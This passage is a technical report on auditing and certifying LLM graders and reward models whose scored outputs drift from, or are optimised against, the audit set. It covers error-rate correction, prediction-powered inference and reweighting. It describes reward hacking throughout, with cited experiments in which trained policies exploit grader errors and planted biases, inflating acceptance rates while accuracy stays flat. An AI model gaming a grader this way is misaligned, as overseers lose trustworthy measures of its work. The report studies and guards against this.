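# How to certify an LLM grader when outputs are optimised against it

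## What an LLM grader is and how the outputs it scores drift from its test set

An LLM grader, called an LLM judge in much of the literature, is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or accepts the outputs of other models. Developers use one when no program can check an answer and human labels cost too much, as with medical advice or essays. They usually validate the grader once, on an audit set, which is a fixed collection of outputs with trusted labels. If its verdicts match the labels well enough, they use it to grade outputs that nobody will label.

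If a developer trains a model to score well with the grader, the model's outputs can differ from those in the audit set, and the error rates from the audit may no longer apply.

### The forms a grader takes

The simplest grader accepts or rejects each output. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave a grader a school maths problem and a proposed solution, followed by the line "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the question was how many they drew altogether. The solution came from the policy, which is the model whose outputs the grader scores, seen as a distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The grader, a Qwen2.5 model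 with 7 billion parameters, scored the solution at 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

The 0.82 comes from how strongly the grader model favours "Yes" over "No" as its next word. A threshold then turns the number into an accept-or-reject verdict. Developers can also ask the grader for a number directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a prompt that requests a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For factual tasks, where the grader may lack the knowledge, it suggests adding a reference answer, which Wang's grader did not have.

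A pairwise grader receives two outputs and picks the better one. This works for collecting preferences, but it doesn't show whether either output is good. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that a grader has to make calibrated absolute judgements to mark a student's solution or supply a reward.

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria. In the set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe as common, the grader returns true or false for each criterion $k$, and the score is

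$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)},$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Say a medical answer earns 5 points for naming the warning sign and 3 for sending the patient to a doctor, and loses 4 for an unsafe dose. An answer that names the sign, forgets the doctor and gives the unsafe dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) credits rubrics with removing the need to calibrate a numeric scale. That is true of each single verdict. The total is still a number, and anyone who sets a pass mark on it has to check what the pass mark means.

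A trained reward model does the same job as a prompted grader. Developers collect pairs of responses to a query $q$, one preferred ($a^+$) and one rejected ($a^-$), and fit a model with a single numeric output $R$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(R(q,a^+) - R(q,a^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of grader in *JudgeStealer*. A prompted grader takes its criteria from the prompt, so developers can change them easily, but its verdicts may also shift with the wording, the order of the responses and the randomness of sampling. A reward model takes its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation. Its training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore says that the absolute score has no probabilistic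 meaning. Generative reward models, which *RightDiff* (2026) treats as a separate category, combine features of both. Developers train them for the task, but they write out a judgement in text before giving a preference.

Much of the theory of over-optimised scores comes from work on reward models, and not all of it carries over to prompted graders. A theorem about an arbitrary function from outputs to numbers covers prompted graders too, but we would need new measurements to know whether a curve fitted to the behaviour of reward models also describes them.

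### Measures of a grader's errors

The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a false-positive rate means little without the true-positive rate at the same threshold.

Agreement with human labels is the share of outputs on which the grader and the human give the same verdict. High agreement can hide a high false-positive rate. If nine in ten outputs in the audit set are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time and has a false-positive rate of 1. What an agreement figure measures also depends on who labelled the outputs. Zhang and colleagues took their gold labels from a majority vote of three stronger LLMs, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with other graders.

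A grader's numeric scores are calibrated when about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that calibration depends on the distribution of outputs being scored and is not an intrinsic property of the grader. They also note that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A grader can therefore rank answers very well even if only 50% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct.

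### Three uses

The mildest use of a grader is measurement, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, and a model answers 40% of the questions correctly. The grader accepts 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 47%, of the model's answers. For a weaker model that answers 20% correctly, it accepts 36%. Both figures are too high, and the true difference of 20 points has shrunk to 11. An analyst who knows the grader's two error rates can correct for them.

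In best-of-N selection, the policy draws N outputs for a prompt and the user receives the one that the grader scores highest. Suppose the policy cannot solve a question, and the grader would pass 5% of its wrong answers. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 5% with one draw, 1 − 0.95¹⁶ or 56% with 16 independent draws, and 96% with 64. This chance rises even though the grader's error rate per answer and the policy's weights stay the same.

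Reinforcement learning also changes the policy. Wang's policies wrote eight solutions to each problem, the grader scored all eight, and an update made the solutions with above-average scores more probable. If the answer of 31 pictures scores 0.82 in a group that averages 0.55, the update makes solutions like it more probable, even though its sum is wrong.

Only differences within the group count here, so a grader can be less accurate on a fixed set and still be more useful as a reward. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against graders that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 and against graders that returned true or false. The ratings gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. Their advantage was most consistent with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, even though its ratings matched the gold labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. Ratings produce fewer ties, and the policy learns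 nothing from a group of tied answers. This result is only tentative evidence, because the model that scored the finished policies was itself an LLM and one of the three that had voted on the gold labels.

Most developers who train on a learned reward also hold the policy back. They keep a frozen copy from before the training, the reference policy, and subtract a penalty from the score $R$ of each output $y$ to prompt $x$:

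$$R(x,y) - \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)].$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the bracket, averaged over the current policy's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that most implementations use this penalty as of 2026. If the current policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to write the 31-picture solution, the bracket is log 10, about 2.3, and with $\beta$ = 0.1 the score drops from 0.82 to 0.59.

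The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of which outputs are right. A correct solution that became ten times as likely would receive exactly the same penalty as an incorrect one that did. In experiments with trained reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. Wang trained without the penalty.

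### How the scored outputs leave the audit set

The audit set is drawn from a distribution of outputs called the audit distribution. The outputs a grader scores in use can differ from this distribution because the subject matter is new, because a new model writes them, or because someone has optimised them against the grader. The subject matter is new, for example, when a team audits a grader on school maths and then applies it to code. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reward modelling, calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the field's central obstacle.

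Wang's results allow a rough comparison between the effects of changing the model and of optimising against the grader. A Qwen2.5 grader with 3 billion parameters scored two policies before either was trained against it, with the threshold set for each policy so that the grader accepted 80% of the correct answers. It accepted 26.5% of the wrong answers from the policy with 0.5 billion parameters and 35.9% of those from the policy with 1.5 billion, a difference of about nine points. Wang then trained each policy against the grader, and between steps 101 and 150 the false-positive rates were 86% for the smaller policy and 78% for the larger. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 33% to 25% for the smaller policy and from 61% to 59% for the larger. The increases in the false-positive rate were several times the initial difference between the two policies, though these are small models on one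 benchmark of school maths, and a run with a KL penalty might have drifted less.

New subject matter and new models arrive independently of the grader's mistakes, so they may make its error rate worse or better. Optimisation, by contrast, pushes outputs towards high scores, and an output can score high either because it is good or because the grader overrates it. The optimiser can't distinguish these cases, so it searches for the grader's errors as much as for good answers.

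Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise alone makes high-scoring outputs less good, on average, than their scores indicate. If noise and true quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a formula in Gao and colleagues implies that an output scoring two points above average is on average only one point better than average. True quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised outputs against the smaller ones, both by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning. True quality, as the large model scored it, first rose and then fell. Independent noise of that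 kind cannot produce a fall, so some of the smaller models' errors must have been ones the optimiser could exploit.

Such errors may be nearly absent from the audit set. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work with a standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which applies to any scalar score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(x,y)/\beta).$$

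Suppose that one kind of wrong output makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs, and that the grader scores it at 1 and everything else at 0. Even a properly run audit of 500 outputs from the reference policy has a 95% chance of containing no example of it. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the formula multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimised policy produces it 69% of the time.

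Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy scores higher even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks the goal.

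The effect can be extreme with prompted graders. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems and grade its own answers without a reference, then trained it on those grades. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou measured accuracy with a hidden anchor on every question, a trusted correctness check that neither the grader nor the training process has access to. The judge–truth gap is the difference between acceptance rate and accuracy, here 0.74. When Zhou trained on exact correctness instead, the acceptance rate did not inflate, which suggests that training on the grader's verdicts caused the inflation. Zhou had made a large gap more likely by suppressing the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and no gap opened on a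 factual benchmark where the model started at 89% correct.

Policies do not exploit every flaw in a grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a rubric grader, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained a policy against it in eight settings. In six, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy did not exploit the bias, perhaps because it produced the rewarded behaviour too rarely to learn that it raised the score. The risk of exploitation therefore depends on the policy and the amount of optimisation as well as the grader's biases. For trained reward models, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much optimisation is worthwhile. The gain in true reward scales as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of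 preference comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation brings no additional gain and risks harm. A prompted grader has no $M$, so the formula cannot be used to decide when to stop optimising against it.

### Certifying a model and certifying a grader

Graders are used to support two kinds of claim, which need different evidence. The first kind is about a model, such as "This model answers at least 35% of these questions correctly." Here the grader is only a measuring instrument, and an inaccurate one is good enough if its error rates are known. The grader from the measurement example, which accepts a quarter of all wrong answers, could support this claim given enough labels.

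"On outputs optimised against it this far, the grader accepts at most 5% of wrong answers" is a claim about the grader. The same test fails the grader outright. A grader that passes on the audit set may also fail once a policy has trained against it. Repairs can mislead in the same way. If a developer removes the grader's bias towards long answers, the policy may exploit its bias towards confident ones instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. A certificate for a grader is a stated claim about its errors that specifies the outputs it covers, the features of those outputs, the tolerance and the confidence level. This report is about such certificates, and it discusses methods for certifying models where their statistics are needed.

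## Measuring the grader on a fixed audit set

An audit on a fixed set gives the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates, each with a margin of error. An analyst can use these rates to correct the grader's acceptance rate, and so estimate how many of a model's outputs are correct without labelling them all. The correction still works if the share of correct outputs changes, but not if either rate changes, as it can when a policy trains against the grader.

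### From sampled outputs to error rates

The auditor draws prompts at random from those the grader will face in use and has the policy write one output for each. Ten solutions to the same maths problem tend to be right or wrong together, so counting them as ten separate cases would make the margins of error too narrow. Someone then labels each output as correct or wrong without seeing the grader's verdict.

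Next, the auditor runs the grader on the same outputs, exactly as it will be run in use, with the same model version, prompt, threshold and number of runs per output. Changing the prompt alone can alter both error rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried three prompt set-ups for a grader of toxic comments, and the one that combined several prompts had lower error rates of both kinds than each single prompt.

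The number of runs matters because a grader can give the same output different scores. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 18 simulated counselling transcripts three times each. On one scale, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between single runs was 0.38, meaning that about 38% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the transcripts. This estimate is rough (0.09 to 0.66) because there were so few transcripts. If the auditor averages three runs but the deployed grader runs only once, the audited scores will be more consistent than the scores used in deployment.

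The auditor then counts how many correct and wrong outputs the grader accepts. Suppose that 200 of 500 outputs are correct, and that the grader accepts 180 of these and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is 180/200, or 0.90, and its false-positive rate is 60/300, or 0.20. Wilson's 95% interval for a proportion runs from 0.85 to 0.93 for the true-positive rate and from 0.16 to 0.25 for the false-positive rate.

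An auditor can estimate the false-positive rate only from wrong outputs. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, an auditor who uses the exact binomial bound needs 59 wrong outputs if the grader accepts none of them, 93 if it accepts one, and 124 if it accepts two. If the policy answers 90% of prompts correctly, finding 59 wrong outputs means labelling about 590 outputs in total. The outputs also have to be new to the developer, because the measured rates will look too good if the developer chose the grader's prompt or threshold on them. Feng and colleagues therefore ask for a separate set for choosing the grader.

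### Whose labels count

All of these calculations treat the label as the truth. This is safe enough for school maths, but for many tasks that developers give to LLM graders, experts disagree about what a good output is.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists scored eight factors on a 5-point scale, using a shared rubric, after spending 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors; values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label does the most damage.

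Much of the disagreement was systematic. On the boundaries and disclaimers factor, one psychiatrist scored 92% of the responses as 2, while another gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, the stricter one said that a high score required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one only required that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. With a pass mark of 3, the lenient psychiatrist passes essentially everything and the strict one fails at least 92%, so a grader's false-positive rate on this factor depends almost entirely on whose labels the auditor uses.

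Averaging the three ratings raised the ICC only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Jafari and colleagues argue that the average is a compromise that reflects no expert's judgement, and that better measurement cannot resolve the disagreement. I would put the second claim less strongly for the boundaries factor. A criterion such as "reminds the user that it is an AI" would probably get consistent answers, although the psychiatrists would still disagree about how much it should count.

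Other studies also suggest that agreement depends on what the raters are judging. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters reached a single-rater ICC of 0.82 on how far a model had recognised the user's condition, but only 0.28 on psychoeducation. The 15-member expert panel in the counselling study reached between 0.03 and 0.26 on its scales. An auditor should therefore measure agreement separately for every criterion the grader applies. Where the experts hold different standards, the auditor should either choose one openly or report the grader's error rates under each.

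Labelling errors can push the measured rates in either direction. Suppose that half the outputs are correct, that the grader accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and that a labeller gets one label in ten wrong at random. Then one in ten of the outputs marked wrong is in fact correct, and the grader accepts 90% of those. The measured false-positive rate is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 0.27, which makes the grader look worse than it is. If another LLM supplies the labels and accepts the same wrong answers as the grader, the audit counts those answers as correct and the measured false-positive rate comes out too low. This error is more dangerous for a certificate because it makes the grader look better than it is. Lamparth and colleagues allow for separate audit distributions for human and LLM labellers, because an estimate of what drives a score depends on who labels the outputs.

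### Correcting an acceptance rate

Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct outputs, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The grader's acceptance rate $a$ is then

$$a = \theta t + (1-\theta) f.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{a - f}{t - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen derived this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM graders. The formula requires $t$ to be larger than $f$, and the closer the two are, the more the division magnifies any error in $a$ or $f$. The same method works for a grader that assigns one of several categories, using a table of how often each true category receives each verdict, but the table needs enough labelled examples in every category.

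In a hypothetical example, a grader with $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.20$ accepts 62% of a model's outputs. The corrected estimate of $\theta$ is (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.60. If the next batch of questions is harder and the grader accepts 48%, the estimate falls to 0.28/0.70 = 0.40. Both estimates are right, because a change in the share of correct outputs changes $\theta$ but not $t$ or $f$.

Now let the false-positive rate rise to 0.50 while 40% of the outputs are correct. The grader accepts 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 66%, and the old correction gives 0.46/0.70, or about 0.66. The model still gets 40% right, but the corrected figure has risen by 26 points. In general, if the false-positive rate moves from $f$ to $f'$ and nothing else changes, the correction is wrong by

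$$\frac{(1-\theta)(f'-f)}{t-f}.$$

A rise of 30 points is only about half of what Wang measured when the smaller policy trained against its grader.

The acceptance rate alone usually cannot show that the grader's error rates have changed. A rate of 66% could come from a model that is right 66% of the time and a grader with the old error rates, or from a model that is right 40% of the time and a grader that now accepts half of all wrong answers. Distinguishing these cases requires new labels. But an acceptance rate above the true-positive rate does reveal a change. If this grader accepts 94% of outputs, the correction gives an impossible accuracy of 1.06, so, sampling error aside, at least one of the error rates must have changed. Lee and colleagues truncate their intervals at 0 and 1, so an analyst who follows them should check the corrected value before truncating it.

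### Which estimates survive which change

Lee and colleagues list five ways to estimate the share of correct outputs from a grader's verdicts and a labelled audit set, and the correction is one of them. A second takes the acceptance rate at face value, and a third ignores the grader and reuses the share of correct outputs in the audit set. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), in its basic form, takes the acceptance rate on the new outputs and adds the average of label minus verdict in the audit set. Conditional calibration uses the audit set to find the share of correct outputs among those accepted and among those rejected, then applies those shares to the new verdicts.

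Each method assumes that something stays the same between the audit set and the new outputs. The table applies all five to the two illustrative changes, with an audit set in which 60% of the outputs are correct. The true answer is 0.40 in both columns.

| Estimate | What it needs | Fewer correct outputs | Also a higher false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate as it stands | The grader's two kinds of error cancel out | 0.48 | 0.66 |
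| Audit labels alone | Same share of correct outputs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PPI | Same average difference between label and verdict | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Conditional calibration | Same share correct among accepted and among rejected outputs | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Error correction | Same true-positive and false-positive rates | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Lee and colleagues simulated the simpler change, holding the accuracy of the new outputs at 50% and varying the accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Only the error correction stayed unbiased. They therefore call their method robust to distribution shift, which is true when only the share of correct outputs shifts. When the false-positive rate rises too, the correction loses its advantage, and in this example it does slightly worse than PPI because it divides the same error by $t - f$.

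Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates by noting that analysts use the same grader and prompt on both sets. But the error rates also depend on the outputs. They acknowledge this limitation, mentioning length, style and prompt type. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results. This works if a policy starts to write more long responses of the same kind as before, but not if the long responses become more deceptive. Each additional group also needs its own labels.

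Best-of-N selection breaks the assumption even when the policy is unchanged. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, and the policy is right 40% of the time. The grader accepts 48% of the outputs, and 0.36/0.48, or 75%, of those are correct. With a large enough N, the user nearly always receives an accepted output. The error correction then estimates accuracy as 0.80/0.70, or 1.14, which is impossible. Conditional calibration gives 75%, which is right if all prompts are equally hard. If instead the policy is right 80% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half, only 47% of the selected outputs are correct, because each prompt in the second half now contributes a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The pooled audit table is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to distinguish them.

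### Precision, and when human labels alone do as well

Even with no shift at all, the corrected figure is uncertain because the analyst has to estimate the two error rates. If the audit set contains $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong outputs, and the grader then scores $n$ new ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(t-f)^2}.$$

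Grading more outputs shrinks only the term with $n$. With rates of 0.90 and 0.20, 100 labelled outputs of each kind and 10,000 graded ones, an estimate of 0.60 has a 95% margin of about 6.9 percentage points. Labelling 200 of the model's new outputs by hand and ignoring the grader would give a margin of 6.8 points, so the 10,000 verdicts add no precision. With the same sample sizes, a grader with error rates of 5% would reduce the margin to 3.6 points.

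Lee and colleagues work out the break-even point, assuming unlimited verdicts. Their formula implies that a grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs cannot beat human labels at any value of $\theta$, the model's true accuracy, unless it is right at least 85% of the time. At 90%, it beats them only if $\theta$ is between about 17% and 83%.

They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and treated those votes as the truth. Over 100 random splits for each of six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven LLM graders they placed on the break-even chart was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where agreement was easier to reach. They also show how to narrow the interval by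 choosing the mix of correct and wrong outputs in the labelled set, starting from a pilot of about ten of each. In the example above, their rule gives 107 correct and 93 wrong outputs, which is close to an even split, but the gain is larger when the acceptance rate is far from one half.

### Testing a claim about the model

Often the developer needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model answers at least 50% of questions correctly. Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a hypothesis test for claims of this kind. They work with failure rates and call a flagged failure a positive, so their error rates are the mirror image of those used here. In terms of acceptance, the test first asks what acceptance rate a model exactly at the limit $\theta_0$ would produce:

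$$a_0 = f + (t-f)\,\theta_0.$$

It then adds a safety margin and certifies the model only if the observed acceptance rate is higher than the total. For a 5% risk of error, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of

$$\frac{a_0(1-a_0)}{n} + \theta_0^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\theta_0)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}.$$

With the same illustrative grader and sample sizes, and a limit of 50%, $a_0$ is 0.55 and the margin is 0.042. A model that the grader accepts 62% of the time passes. Treating the two error rates as known exactly would reduce the margin to 0.008 and certify too many bad models.

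Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying a model that is really below the limit is at most the chosen level, say 5%, plus a remainder that shrinks as the labelled and graded sets grow. They call this strict finite-sample control, but the theorem does not quantify the remainder, and the proof relies on a normal approximation that they say may be imprecise when the labelled set is tiny or failures are rare. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, the observed rate of false certification stayed within 5%.

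The proof also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the labelled and the graded outputs. Suppose that the false-positive rate has risen to 50% on the graded outputs and the model is right only 40% of the time. The grader accepts 66% of the outputs, which is above the threshold of 59.2%, so the test certifies a model that is ten percentage points below the limit. Grading more outputs would make this mistake more likely.

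Feng and colleagues also derive when their test detects good models more often than a test on the human labels alone. For large samples, the condition in the notation used here is

$$(t-f)^2 > \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\theta_0^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{\theta} + (1-\theta_0)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{1-\theta}\right].$$

For a model that is right 60% of the time and a limit of 50%, the grader with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 does not meet the condition, because the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.57. If its false-positive rate were 0.10, it would meet the condition, with 0.64 on the left and 0.39 on the right. The condition is much harder to meet when failures are rare. To show that a model with 95% accuracy exceeds a 90% limit, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.10 must accept about 98% of correct outputs. Otherwise, its wrong rejections of the many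 correct outputs obscure the few real failures.

### Prediction-powered inference and constrained maximum likelihood

In the same experiments, tests built on PPI usually certified more of the good models than Feng and colleagues' test, because the error correction uses the labelled outputs only to estimate $t$ and $f$, while PPI also uses what they show about $\theta$. This makes PPI more precise when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs in question, but biased when they are not.

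*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a large-sample variance that holds for both the refined version, PPI++, and ordinary maximum likelihood. For 200 random labels and 10,000 verdicts from the grader with rates of 0.90 and 0.20, this variance implies a margin of about 4.9 points, compared with 6.9 for the error correction. PPI++ is the better choice if the analyst has fresh labels from the policy under evaluation. The error correction is for old labels, and only when there is reason to believe that the error rates have not changed.

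Shen and colleagues' method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates $\theta$, $t$ and $f$ together by choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. To keep the estimates stable when labels are few, it restricts $t$ and $f$ to a plausible range, by default a 75% interval computed from the labelled outputs. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping the outputs by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarce. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction would save about one label in ten.

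Restricting $t$ and $f$ to a range introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case where the analyst fixes both at chosen values. If those values are wrong, more data does not remove the bias, and beyond some sample size the unrestricted method is more accurate. Their theory does not cover the default procedure, which uses the same labels to set the range and to fit the model. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, an earlier workshop version, instead took the range from known bounds on the grader's performance. Such bounds usually come from audits on other models' outputs. If the present policy has trained against the grader, the grader's real false-positive rate on that policy's outputs may lie outside them. The method would then force the estimate back towards the old rate and count the excess acceptances as correct answers.

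## Checking whether the audit carries over to other domains and models

A new domain or model can change a grader's error rates even if nobody has optimised the outputs against the grader. The auditor can check whether the old rates still apply, but every dependable check needs some labels for the new outputs.

### How the meaning of a score can change

Let $X$ be the grader's full input (the prompt, the output and any reference answer), $S$ the grader's score, and $Y$ the label (1 for a correct output, 0 for a wrong one). Moving to a new domain or model changes which inputs occur. It may also change the share of outputs with a given score that are correct, and the change in inputs can cause this.

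Suppose a maths grader gives a score of 0.8 to two kinds of solution: short ones, which are right 90% of the time, and long ones, which are right 50% of the time. In the audit set, three quarters of the solutions with this score are short, so 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80%, are right, and the score is calibrated. A new model answers the same problems, but three quarters of its solutions with this score are long. Only 60% of the new model's solutions scored 0.8 are therefore right, even though the grader scores each solution as it did before.

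The audit set contains enough information to correct for this if the auditor has recorded the length of each solution. With only the scores, the auditor cannot tell from the new data that anything has changed. The relation can also change because the labels do, for example when a new panel of experts applies a stricter standard to the same outputs, and reweighting the old labels cannot correct for that.

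### Reweighting the audit set

Importance weighting counts each audit example more or less heavily, depending on how common inputs like it are among the new outputs. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{audit}}(x)}.$$

In the example, short solutions get a weight of 1/3 and long ones a weight of 3. The weighted share of correct solutions is 0.75 × ⅓ × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5, or 60%, which is right. Afrin and Shihab state the general result for any loss $\ell$ and any function $g$ that recalibrates the score:

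$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(g(S),Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)].$$

This holds under two conditions. An input must have the same chance of being correct in both sets, and every kind of input among the new outputs must also occur in the audit set. In practice, describing outputs in more detail makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. If $X$ is the full text and the labelling standard stays the same, the first is nearly automatic, because a given solution to a given problem is right or wrong wherever it appears. But the second usually fails, because the same full text hardly ever appears in both sets. If $X$ is only the output's length, the sets overlap well, but long solutions from the new model may be right less often than equally long ones from the old model.

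Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, which measures this loss, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 75 short solutions at a weight of 1/3 and 25 long ones at a weight of 3, the 100 labels have an effective sample size of about 43. A low effective sample size means that a few examples dominate the estimate, but a high one doesn't show that the audit set covers the new outputs. Suppose that half of the new outputs are code, which the audit set lacks, and that the other half have the same mix as the audit set. Every audit example then has an exact weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100, although the audit has no evidence about half of the new outputs. The weights should average 1, so an average of 0.5 would reveal the problem, but software often hides it by rescaling the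 weights to average 1.

Afrin and Shihab found something similar when they tried the method on real changes of domain. They trained a classifier to tell audit questions from new ones by their words and two-word phrases, and computed the weights from the classifier's probabilities. In the median case the classifier separated the two sets perfectly, so the audit set contained nothing that resembled the new questions. Yet after clipping and rescaling, the weights were almost equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, and recalibrating with them gave the same average error as recalibrating without them. On artificial data with overlapping sets, the same code recovered nearly all of the possible improvement, so the failure on real domains probably came from the lack of overlap. Describing the questions by other features might have shown more overlap.

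Weighting can also fail between two models that answer the same prompts. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank five policies by reweighting outputs from just one of them. A technique for evening out the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% for the three policies that differed most from the first, but the method still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also measured coverage directly. They defined the region of text that contains 90% of a new policy's outputs, based on the probability the policy assigns to them, and counted how many of the first policy's outputs fell inside. For those three policies, only 19% to 49% did. Unreliable probabilities also contributed to the failure. Even for a copy of the first policy run with a different random seed, the raw effective sample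 size was 26% when it should have been close to 100%.

An auditor who can run the new policy can use fresh outputs instead of reweighting old ones. Generating and grading them is usually inexpensive, so the labels are the main expense.

### Why a difference in accuracy is a poor warning

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a large difference between a model's accuracy in the audited domain and in the new one is a warning sign that the audit won't carry over. They used 13 graders and eight domains, including school maths, code, summaries and reading comprehension. For each grader, they fitted a recalibration map in one domain and applied it in another. They repeated this for eight of the graders using answers from a different model, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

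Their measure of failure is calibration error, the average distance between the recalibrated score $g(S)$ and the real share of correct outputs at that score. The average of these distances can't be smaller than the distance between the averages. So if $\pi$ is the model's accuracy in a domain and $\mu$ is the average recalibrated score there,

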